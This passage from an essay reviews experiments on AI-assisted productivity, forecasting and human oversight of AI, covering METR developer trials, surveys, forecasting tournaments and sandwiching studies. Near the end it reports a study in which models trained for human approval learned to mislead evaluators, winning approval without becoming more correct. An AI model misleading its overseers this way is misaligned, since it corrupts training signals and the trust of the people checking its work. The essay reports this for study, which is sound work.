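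Optimism matters more than its place in that list suggests. The developers were free to ignore the AI, so access to it could not have slowed them down if they had known when it would help and used it only then. Some said they had used it more than usual because they were in an experiment, and some may have accepted slower work because it was easier. Apart from these cases, the slowdown means that they often chose to use AI when they would have been faster without it.

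Like these developers, alignment researchers have years of experience and much unwritten knowledge. But they also write a lot of new code for a single experiment and then discard it. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects and unfamiliar code.

### Remembering a speed-up that did not happen

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 percent. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20 percent, which was wrong by about 40 percentage points. People outside the trial did no better. After reading a detailed description of it, 34 economists predicted a saving of 39 percent and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38 percent.

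The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without (1 would be a perfect correlation). The 19 percent figure comes from times they reported. They had a reasonable idea of how long they had worked, but not of how long the same work would have taken under the other condition.

The time a task would have taken without AI is much harder to know, because a developer who spends two hours fixing a bug with AI can't then fix it for the first time alone. The average developer in the trial did about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, too few for a 19 percent difference to be obvious. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and people may remember easier work as taking less time, though that is a guess.

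A researcher who says that AI has improved their thinking is also making a comparison with how they would have done without it. Programmers can at least time their work, but a researcher who spent a week discussing an idea with an AI system has to imagine which idea they would have had otherwise and whether it would have been better. Such reports are therefore weak evidence that AI improves research judgment, even when they come from capable and honest people.

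Becker and colleagues found that code quality was similar with and without AI, and the trial does not show that the developers misjudged the work itself. Someone can judge accurately whether a program works and still misjudge how much a tool contributed to it. For alignment, the first judgment matters more, but the second affects how much researchers let the tool do.

The trial was also small and covered one kind of work. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, examines what would happen if other teams repeated the trial elsewhere.

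If effects varied between settings as much as they do in medical and economic trials, repeat trials with the same AI could find that developers using it took anywhere from 55 percent less time to 193 percent more. The reanalysis estimates a 66 to 79 percent probability that AI slowed developers on average. A team that reported a large speedup in early 2025 may therefore have been right.

### The follow-up trial and its missing data

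METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers were already using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller and less mature. The table adds the equivalent speed uplift, where 1 means no change.

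| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The estimate for the returning developers moved by 37 percentage points. *Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of research on AI programming, mistakenly describes it as essentially unchanged. But both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, so neither result clearly shows a speed-up. METR (2026) does not trust either result, mainly because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were often missing.

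Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. If AI helped these developers the most, the trial underestimated the average speed-up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that the keenest users gain the most, but they could all overestimate their gains and still be right that they gain more than other people do.

Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out such tasks can make the trial underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take two hours each without AI, and that AI saves 10 percent of the time on eight of them and 90 percent on the other two. AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 14.8, a saving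 of 26 percent. If the developer submits only the eight, the trial finds a saving of 10 percent.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning they had to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was, and AI less useful.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks this contributed to the refusals, since a developer who dislikes working without AI might do it for $150 but not for $50. If so, the lower pay also biased the estimated speed-up downward. It may also have put off other developers, such as those with well-paid alternatives, and nobody knows whether their absence would raise or lower the estimate.

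Agents caused a different problem, because people often work on something else while an agent is running. Suppose an agent takes an hour on a task, and the developer spends 10 minutes instructing it and checking its work and the other 50 on an unrelated bug. Reporting the full hour would make AI look slower than it was and hide most of the benefit of running agents in parallel, while reporting 10 minutes may leave out the time spent switching between tasks.

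Quality may also have differed. Some developers said they wrote different amounts of tests or documentation depending on whether they could use AI. Extra tests written with AI would make it look slower than it was for equivalent work, while careless code would make it look faster.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. It calls its data only very weak evidence about the size of the increase. Part of its case rests on conversations with the developers, but this kind of self-report had proved unreliable in the first trial. The withheld tasks are stronger evidence because they reflect what people did.

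At least one possible bias runs in the opposite direction. If a year of using AI had made developers slower at working without it, that loss would appear in the comparison as a benefit of AI.

### Refusing to work without AI

The refusals are informative even though they damaged the trial. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. If many programmers feel this way, experimenters will struggle to recruit a comparison group, and the people they do recruit will be increasingly unusual.

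A programmer's refusal to work without AI is poor evidence of how much faster AI makes them. Most developers in the 2025 trial kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed them down on average. People may prefer a tool because it makes work more pleasant, or because they have forgotten how tolerable the work was before. Refusing to work without AI also doesn't show that someone has lost the ability to do so.

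In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. METR regards this as weak evidence because it had to use an AI model to estimate respondents' salaries, and some people named sums larger than their entire pay. Employees also don't receive most of the value of their work, so what they would pay for a tool is a poor measure of its value to their employer.

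METR considered several ways around the problem. It could run shorter experiments with higher pay. It could assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, which would stop developers from withholding particular tasks but give them more reason to refuse to take part. It could also give everyone the same task, as many experiments did before 2025, which would be somewhat less realistic but would prevent participants from choosing tasks to suit the AI.

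### A comparison of two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes a pilot in which all participants did the same task and none had to work without AI. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing AI model further training. This is real AI engineering that alignment researchers might well have to do.

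People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. METR published the result as a research note, which goes through less review than its full reports.

The figure is for one model relative to another, so it can't be compared directly with the 2025 trial. If people using Opus 4.6 were twice as fast at this task as people without AI, those using Fable 5 would be about 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, they would be 1.8 times as fast. The pilot was designed so that nobody had to give up AI, so it doesn't show how much faster people were with Opus 4.6 than without AI.

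A speed-up of 1.8 times also does not mean that the final script was 1.8 times better. In a hypothetical case, people with Opus 4.6 might cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 over eight hours. People with Fable 5 might reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, then get it down only to 18 because the easy improvements have run out. If they got it down to 5 minutes instead, the speed-up would still be 1.8 times, but the result would be much more valuable.

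The speed-up also doesn't show what the person contributed. It is measured in human working time, so a model that needs less supervision will score well even if the person adds nothing to its work. Testing for complementarity requires comparing people working with Fable 5 to Fable 5 working alone. METR's two trials of developers also lacked this comparison, since they compared people with AI to people without it. In 2025, METR had preliminary evidence that agents working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation and tests. People were adding something the agents lacked at that time, but more capable agents may need less of that help.

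### What technical workers report

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 for its report *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how the question was worded.

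METR asked people how long it would have taken to produce equally valuable work without AI, and also what fraction of the value would have remained without it. It designed the two wordings to get roughly the same answer, but they did not. Apparently many people had no settled figure in mind and worked one out in response to the question.

The sample is also unusual. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, while a far higher share of its own staff and their contacts did. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire. About 70 percent of participants were paid, which may have drawn in some who were less interested.

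METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may do work that AI helps with less, or they may be giving too much weight to METR's earlier results. METR tentatively prefers a third explanation, that its staff answered more accurately because they knew how badly the developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect. If so, people can correct this kind of overconfidence once somebody has measured it. But nobody measured how productive the METR staff were, so their lower estimates are not necessarily more accurate.

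METR examined the seven people who reported a tenfold or greater gain in value on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two, and was confident that both were overstating the gain. It doubted the claims of two others because their descriptions did not fit what it knew of agents' abilities. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

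It is unclear how far to discount the typical answer of a threefold speed-up, which would mean 67 percent less time. If respondents overestimated the saving by 40 percentage points, as the developers did in 2025, the true saving would be 27 percent and the speed-up about 1.4 times. But the error may have changed since then, because AI improved a great deal in the intervening year and people may notice a large saving more easily than a small one.

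### How speed and value come apart

Even if everyone reported their time perfectly, the gain in speed could differ from the gain in value, because AI changes which tasks people do. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work.

A hypothetical researcher with a 40-hour week illustrates the difference. Without AI, an analysis takes 10 hours and is worth 10 points, while a data dashboard also takes 10 hours but is worth only 2. The researcher does four analyses a week and no dashboards, for 40 points. AI cuts an analysis to 8 hours and a dashboard to 1. The researcher now does the same four analyses in 32 hours and uses the remaining 8 to make eight dashboards, for 56 points.

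| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks | 40 hours of analyses now take 32 | 1.25 |
| Speed on the new mix of tasks | 120 hours of work now take 40 | 3 |
| Value | 56 points instead of 40 | 1.4 |

This researcher could truthfully report a threefold speed-up, though most of it comes from dashboards that were not worth making before. The example's numbers match the survey's medians by design, but those medians could have other causes. Value can also rise by more than speed if AI makes possible an important task that nobody could have attempted before.

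Work by METR's staff provides some evidence that people do switch to less valuable tasks. In *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*, METR's Amy Deng (2026) examined 5,305 records of work that seven METR employees did with Claude Code in January 2026. She had an AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of each session, then divided that by the time the employee had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one employee to 13 for another.

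Deng treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain. She checked the AI's estimates against 34 made by people and found them typically within a factor of two or three, and mostly too high. The records also cover only work people chose to give Claude Code. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done overall. One employee also went through eight submitted code changes, and those that would not have existed without AI accounted for about 47 percent of the estimated time.

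The employee with the ratio of 13 ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran just over one. This suggests that experiments in which people do one task at a time miss some of what AI makes possible. It could also mean that this employee was producing more work of lower value, and Deng's data aren't enough to tell which.

Someone else may have to check all this output. According to *Vibe Coding*, Faros AI analyzed records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams and found that individuals were still getting more done in May 2026. But time spent reviewing changes, bugs per developer and incidents per change had each grown several times faster than those gains. The records lack a randomized comparison group, so AI may not have caused all of this. Still, an individual's speed can overstate a team's progress if colleagues have to find and fix the mistakes.

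### From coding speed to research judgment

These studies make it likely that AI now speeds up much of the programming in alignment research, but nobody has measured well by how much. The gain in research output depends partly on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. METR (2026) treats this as unknown and calculates results for a range of assumptions.

Results are much easier to judge in coding than in most alignment questions. For example, a program may fail its tests, a script may run in 20 minutes instead of 60, or a colleague who knows the project may reject a change. The developers in METR's first trial had all the usual feedback on their code but still misjudged AI's effect on their work, because none of that feedback measured it.

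Kwa (2026) tried to anticipate what will limit researchers once agents can do nearly all the execution. Three METR researchers spent two hours acting out two working days with imaginary AI systems that could succeed half the time on tasks that take humans about 200 hours. Most thought they got three to five times as much done as they would have with the AI of February 2026, though Kwa does not put much weight on the number. Agents carried out ideas as soon as anyone thought of them, so the researchers stopped developing ideas beforehand and spent their time understanding results, checking them and deciding what to do next.

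One participant, Tom Cunningham, compared his role to that of a professor running a laboratory. He said many such professors lack the time to follow detailed arguments, so their junior colleagues have little incentive to check them, and the laboratory may produce superficial papers. He was less worried about agents, because people can easily have the agents' work verified. That hope is reasonable for code but less so for the fuzzy tasks in alignment research, where the verifying agent may share the first agent's mistakes. Because the exercise was a game, it shows only what experienced researchers expect to struggle with.

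METR's trials could not test how people choose problems, because developers had to choose their tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI. This made the time comparison fair but excluded one of the main parts of research judgment. Task choice still affected the results of the follow-up. Developers withheld the tasks that suited AI best, and some said that with agents they had started taking on different kinds of work that relied on AI's strengths. METR had to treat this as a source of error, but it may be the study's most important observation for alignment. If alignment researchers similarly drift toward problems with measurable answers, they could publish more while giving less attention to finding the right definitions or deciding what a safety test implies.

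Researchers who chose more measurable problems would not necessarily be choosing worse ones, since some measurable problems may deserve more attention than they used to get. To test whether AI leads researchers to choose worse problems, an experiment would have to give AI to researchers at random before they chose what to work on, then have people who did not know who had used it judge the choices. Choosing the judges would be hard because experts disagree about which alignment research is good.

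## Forecasting experiments: whether AI advice makes people's predictions better

Forecasting is a useful test of judgment because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Experts disagree about which alignment research is good, but they can agree on whether a share index closed above a certain level on December 29. Like a researcher, a forecaster has to find evidence, weigh it and decide how confident to be. The outcome isn't known until some weeks later, so an AI can't have memorized it.

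### Scoring a forecast

For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast of 70 percent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Someone who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

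The score gives people no reason to exaggerate. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.21 on average (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). A forecast of 100 percent averages 0.30, which is worse, because it scores 0 seven times in ten and 1 the other three. The score also depends on both calibration and how well someone distinguishes events that happen from events that don't. If 30 percent of the events on a list happen, someone who gives each of them a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. To do better, they have to give higher probabilities to the events that happen.

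### A good assistant and a deliberately bad one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, tested whether an AI assistant improves people's forecasts. In November 2023, 991 people answered six questions about figures for the end of that year. They could type any number, so the researchers measured how far each answer was from the truth instead of using Brier scores. Everyone had to consult a chatbot at least once, and random assignment decided which one they got:

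- The good assistant was GPT-4 Turbo, then a new model from OpenAI, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptionally accurate record in forecasting tournaments.
- The bad assistant was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before).
- The control group got an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast at all.

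Compared with the control group, people's errors were 24 percent smaller with the good assistant and 28 percent smaller with the bad one, and the difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance. The table shows each assistant's error when Schoenegger and colleagues asked it directly for a forecast, and the average error of the people in each group. An error of 1 equals one standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question.

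| Question | Good assistant alone | Bad assistant alone | Control group | People with good assistant | People with bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
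| Commercial flights in operation | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers in December | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–ruble exchange rate | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The Bitcoin question, the only one on which people with the good assistant did worse than the control group, has a large effect on the averages. Without it, the gain is 41 percent with the good assistant and 29 percent with the bad one, the order one would expect. But Schoenegger and colleagues dropped the question only after seeing the data, and the result is fragile because it depends so much on one of six questions.

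The most likely reason that even an assistant built to give bad advice helped is that many participants had little idea of the right order of magnitude. Some guesses were so extreme that group averages differed by up to a thousandfold on certain questions, and the researchers had to trim outliers from every group, although they had planned to do so only for the control group. If the true figure is 10,000 and someone would have guessed a million, accepting an assistant's suggestion of 14,600 removes nearly all of their error, even though the suggestion is 46 percent too high. On the exchange rate, which anyone could look up, people with the bad assistant did worse than the control group.

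If this explanation is right, the experiment mostly shows that an AI can supply a fact people lack. That is useful, but alignment researchers seldom need help with orders of magnitude. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) tested AI agents that joined group discussions about sports. The agents improved forecasts about the teams, but apparently not over/under forecasts, in which people bet on whether a number will be above or below a bookmaker's line. The paper suggests that agents help only when people know enough about the task. An over/under line also rules out wild guesses, so an agent has fewer large errors to correct.

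Another difficulty is that the experiment compared two kinds of AI assistance. Schoenegger and colleagues sensibly gave the control group a weak chatbot, because having to open a website and chat might itself make people think harder about the questions. A fourth group with no AI would have shown the full gain from using GPT-4 Turbo. That gain is larger than 24 percent if the weak chatbot helped people, and smaller if it distracted or misled them.

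Schoenegger and colleagues also expected weaker forecasters to gain the most, but the data did not consistently support this. They had measured skill with only a few quick questions, such as the probability of a strong earthquake before the end of the year, so they could only roughly separate the better half of participants from the worse half.

The researchers also expected the assistants to make the crowd's combined forecast less accurate. The median of many forecasts usually beats most of the individual ones, but that advantage shrinks if everyone gets the same number from the same chatbot. The data did not consistently support this prediction either, which is mildly encouraging about whether people's errors stay independent when they use AI. But in an experiment by Fügener and colleagues, AI advice made individuals more accurate and could still make the crowd less accurate.

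### Predicting the results of experiments

Predicting an experiment's results is closer to research judgment than predicting the number of flights. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) used an unpublished study of how people judge men and women who get angry at work. It had 24 results to predict, such as how much anger changes women's ratings of a man's competence.

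At the University of Auckland, 223 people from a university subject pool forecast all 24 results unaided, then revised their forecasts using either a GPT-4 chatbot or ordinary internet searches. The typical squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot and from 0.30 to 0.28 with searches. Only the chatbot group's improvement was statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the search group's. The experiment gives good evidence that the chatbot helped, but little evidence that it helped more than a search engine.

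Lippert and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for forecasts directly. Its typical error was 0.09, the same as that of a cohort of 119 researchers. The people with the chatbot could have reached 0.09 by copying its answers, but they closed less than a quarter of the gap.

Averaging people's forecasts improved accuracy more than the chatbot did. The average of the chatbot group's first, unaided forecasts had an error of 0.13, well below the typical error of an individual who had used the chatbot. After the revisions, the error of the group average fell to 0.08, so in this case sharing an adviser did not make the group's average less accurate.

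Averaging cannot remove an error that most people share. The 119 researchers overestimated how much gender bias the study would find. In particular, they expected a backlash against angry women, which did not reliably appear. They may have relied on the same published literature, which included a well-known finding of this backlash.

### Whether the pair beats the AI

The Auckland result fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, in which a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone when the AI is the better of the two. It also suggests why this happens, since people with the chatbot could decide how much of its advice to accept and accepted too little.

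An AI that receives human advice can also give it the wrong weight. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) compared 12 language models with 925 human forecasters on 31 yes-or-no questions and found the two crowds about equally accurate. In a second study, GPT-4 and Claude 2 revised their forecasts after seeing the median human forecast, which improved their accuracy by 17 to 28 percent. Averaging the human and machine forecasts worked even better. An average uses fixed weights, so it doesn't depend on either side judging how much to trust the other. However, those models are long obsolete, and an equal average makes less sense when one side is much more accurate.

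A market can also combine forecasts from people and AI without anyone taking advice. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran prediction markets on whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. Traders bought and sold contracts on each outcome, and the price served as the forecast. Some traders were people from the relevant discipline who had read the paper, and others were simple programs trained on 402 earlier replications. Except in marketing and education, the mixed markets matched or beat program-only markets. This is some evidence that people who know their field and programs complement each other. But the test covered only 30 findings, five per discipline, and the programs were far simpler than current language models.

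*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a more direct test. In this pilot, students and other adults in Berkeley discussed questions from the prediction market Polymarket in teams of three, and then each entered their own forecasts. Some teams had access to one of four language models. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50 percent would score 25.

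| Forecaster | Number of people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The average for all 42 people with AI works out to about 13.6, hardly better than for people without it and far worse than for the AI alone. Ming emphasizes the nine who scored 3.8, better than any of the four models. These nine scored higher than the other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives. General reasoning ability predicted accuracy among people working without AI, but not among AI users as a whole.

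If this result holds up, some people can amplify their judgment with AI, and it may be possible to select or train them. But the evidence is thin. Ming sorted people into styles after the fact, and the nine people could have come from as few as three teams, whose members had discussed every question together. Ming writes that these nine matched or exceeded the market, but their 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5. People who mostly adopted the AI's answers also did much worse than the AI, which is odd. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger replication.

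Ming also tried a model that responded with questions instead of answers. Thirty percent of its users reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21 percent in the main experiment. But the people who would probably have copied an answer did no better than people without AI, and users disliked the model.

### Why good advice is hard to use

Over-reliance and excessive caution can keep people from benefiting from good advice, and so can not knowing how good the advice is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that this uncertainty may prevent even a perfectly rational person from benefiting.

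When people know how an AI's forecasts relate to the truth, they can gain from any information in those forecasts that their own lack. They can work out which part of the AI's forecast they could not have predicted from their own, then adjust their forecast in that direction by the right amount. When they don't know how accurate the AI is, such an adjustment is sure to help only if:

shared error < AI's link to the truth × share of noise in the person's forecasts

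Shared error is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, which measures how far they tend to err in the same direction. The AI's link to the truth is the smallest plausible covariance between its forecasts and what happens. For example, if this link is 0.5 and 40 percent of the variation in the person's forecasts is noise, the shared error can be at most 0.2. If the person becomes a better forecaster and only 10 percent is noise, the limit falls to 0.05. A better forecaster therefore needs an AI whose mistakes differ more from their own. If the person and the AI tend to err in opposite directions, the condition always holds.

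Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025. On ForecastBench, a large set of forecasting questions, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96. Part of this correlation may come from the yes-or-no format of the questions, which would make it weaker evidence against complementarity than it appears. If two people say about 70 percent on every question for unrelated reasons, both will be about 0.3 too low whenever the event happens and 0.7 too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors will be almost perfectly correlated.

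The results for 43 social science experiments are more informative because the forecasters had to predict the size of an effect. The correlation between GPT-5's errors and the human errors was only 0.22, but adding GPT-5's forecasts to the human ones reduced the error by just 3 percent. A statistical rescaling of the human forecasts, without AI, had already cut the error in half. When Byun and Wilder told GPT-5 to reason as a contrarian, its own forecasts got worse, but the combined forecasts improved by about 6 percent because its errors now tended to run opposite to the human ones. So the AI that forecasts best alone may not be the best adviser. However, of the 12 pairings of instructions and question sets they examined, using the contrarian instruction on these experiments was the only one that turned a positive correlation negative.

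Researchers who consult an AI about untested ideas are in the situation Byun and Wilder describe. They can collect hundreds of predictions in an afternoon, but checking them may take months of experiments.

### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

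Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and with little chance to update their forecasts, which they normally discuss and revise. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. Good Judgment also pointed out that the benchmark shows forecasters the current market price, and that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices.

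*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) followed this up by comparing 527 entries with the price they had been shown. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price itself. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on a 100-point index without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. The models improved greatly with this advice but lost some of its value by departing from it, a mistake much like the one people with chatbots made in Auckland.

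Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more recent comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, and a team of the ten best AI systems. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus gave the professionals three days per question, let them discuss their forecasts, and hid those forecasts from the AI systems. These conditions answer much of Good Judgment's objection.

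In the latest results, published on December 1 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means giving about 22 percent more probability to what happened, for example 61 percent instead of 50, while a 0.26-point lead means giving about 0.3 percent more. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system.

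Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. The tournament results are better evidence that they equal the best humans than that they beat them. Either way, a typical person with an AI assistant is no longer the strongest forecaster available.

### What the person still adds

The professionals' tie with the AI systems may overstate what people can do unaided. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. A year earlier, he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. If the Metaculus professionals also used AI, the tournament compared experts using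 AI with AI alone, and the experts added almost nothing on average. But Metaculus didn't assign them to work with or without AI, so the tie can't show how much AI contributed to their forecasts.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI. This could still be right, because combining the forecasts of two equally accurate forecasters can improve accuracy if their mistakes differ. Good Judgment's best example is the US central bank's September 2025 meeting. Its forecasters were certain of an interest rate cut, while the market probability was in the low 90s and an AI system that relied on market data went below 90 percent before catching up. The bank did cut rates, but a forecast of 92 percent on an event that happens has a Brier score of only 0.0064, so one such case is weak evidence about who has better judgment.

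Most people would now probably forecast most accurately by copying the AI's forecast unchanged. They would do better than they did alone, but by the definitions used here this is automation. Relying on the AI this way can be sensible in forecasting, where hundreds of resolved questions show how far to trust a system even if nobody follows its reasoning. People may also contribute in ways that these scores don't measure, especially by deciding which questions are worth asking, because the experiments and tournaments fixed the questions in advance.

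Alexander lists conditional forecasts as an open challenge for AI. These predict what will happen if something else happens first, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. They are also hard to score, because a forecast can't be checked if its condition is never met. Many of the decisions that alignment research is meant to inform depend on forecasts of this kind. For example, if an AI system forecasts that a new model will behave safely once deployed, and the developers decide not to deploy it, nobody learns whether the forecast was right.

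## Experiments on checking the work of AI systems

People who train an AI system usually have to judge its work as soon as they get it, whereas a forecaster can wait to find out whether a forecast was right. They score the system's answers, and eventually they will have to decide whether an argument that a new system is safe holds up. If they accept bad work, training rewards it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model for human approval can make people approve its answers more often while barely making the answers more correct.

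Experiments on scalable oversight have tested several ways for AI to help human judges, and in each case it matters whether they judged better or only deferred more to the AI.

### Testing people who don't know the answer

An experiment on checking an AI's work needs questions that the experimenters can answer reliably but the participants can't. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design she called sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of the participants and that of experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and experts score the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on large amounts of both good research and nonsense.

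The participants are in roughly the position of researchers checking the work of a system more capable than they are, except that someone can catch the participants' mistakes. Experimenters usually do this with a hidden answer key instead of experts.

### Questioning an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simple version of this design. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions came from exams in specialized subjects. Others covered stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each.

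| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| People with the AI, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, which is complementarity, even though the AI was stronger than the people. The participants did more than defer to the AI. They asked it for facts and definitions before asking about the question as a whole. Some asked whether each possible answer was true or false, starting a new conversation each time, and looked for contradictions. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and then found it in the text. They learned to trust the AI's facts but not its long chains of reasoning.

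Participants also became more confident. On the exam questions, their confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent while their accuracy rose from 57 to 75 percent, so they went from mildly underconfident to mildly overconfident. When their combined vote showed the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81 percent of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to object.

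The experiment was also very small. Only eight people were left after Bowman and colleagues excluded the best participant from each of the two groups of five, because those two scored 84 and 89 percent without help and so did not need the AI. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which alignment researchers can't do, although accuracy hardly improved from the first half of the test to the second.

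### Written critiques

An AI can also point out flaws in a piece of work and leave the verdict to a person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries of longer texts. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted. People found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time on their own and 45 percent of the time when they could see eight critiques written by a model.

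The assisted reviewers might have found more faults by accepting whatever the model suggested. To check, the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged whether each criticism was valid, and they approved 71 percent of those from reviewers with AI help and 73 percent of those from reviewers without it. The assisted reviewers therefore found more real faults without becoming noticeably less selective. But most of their criticisms came directly from the model, and they edited only 15 percent of the ones they adopted, so they were mainly amplifying their power of selection, in Ashby's sense.

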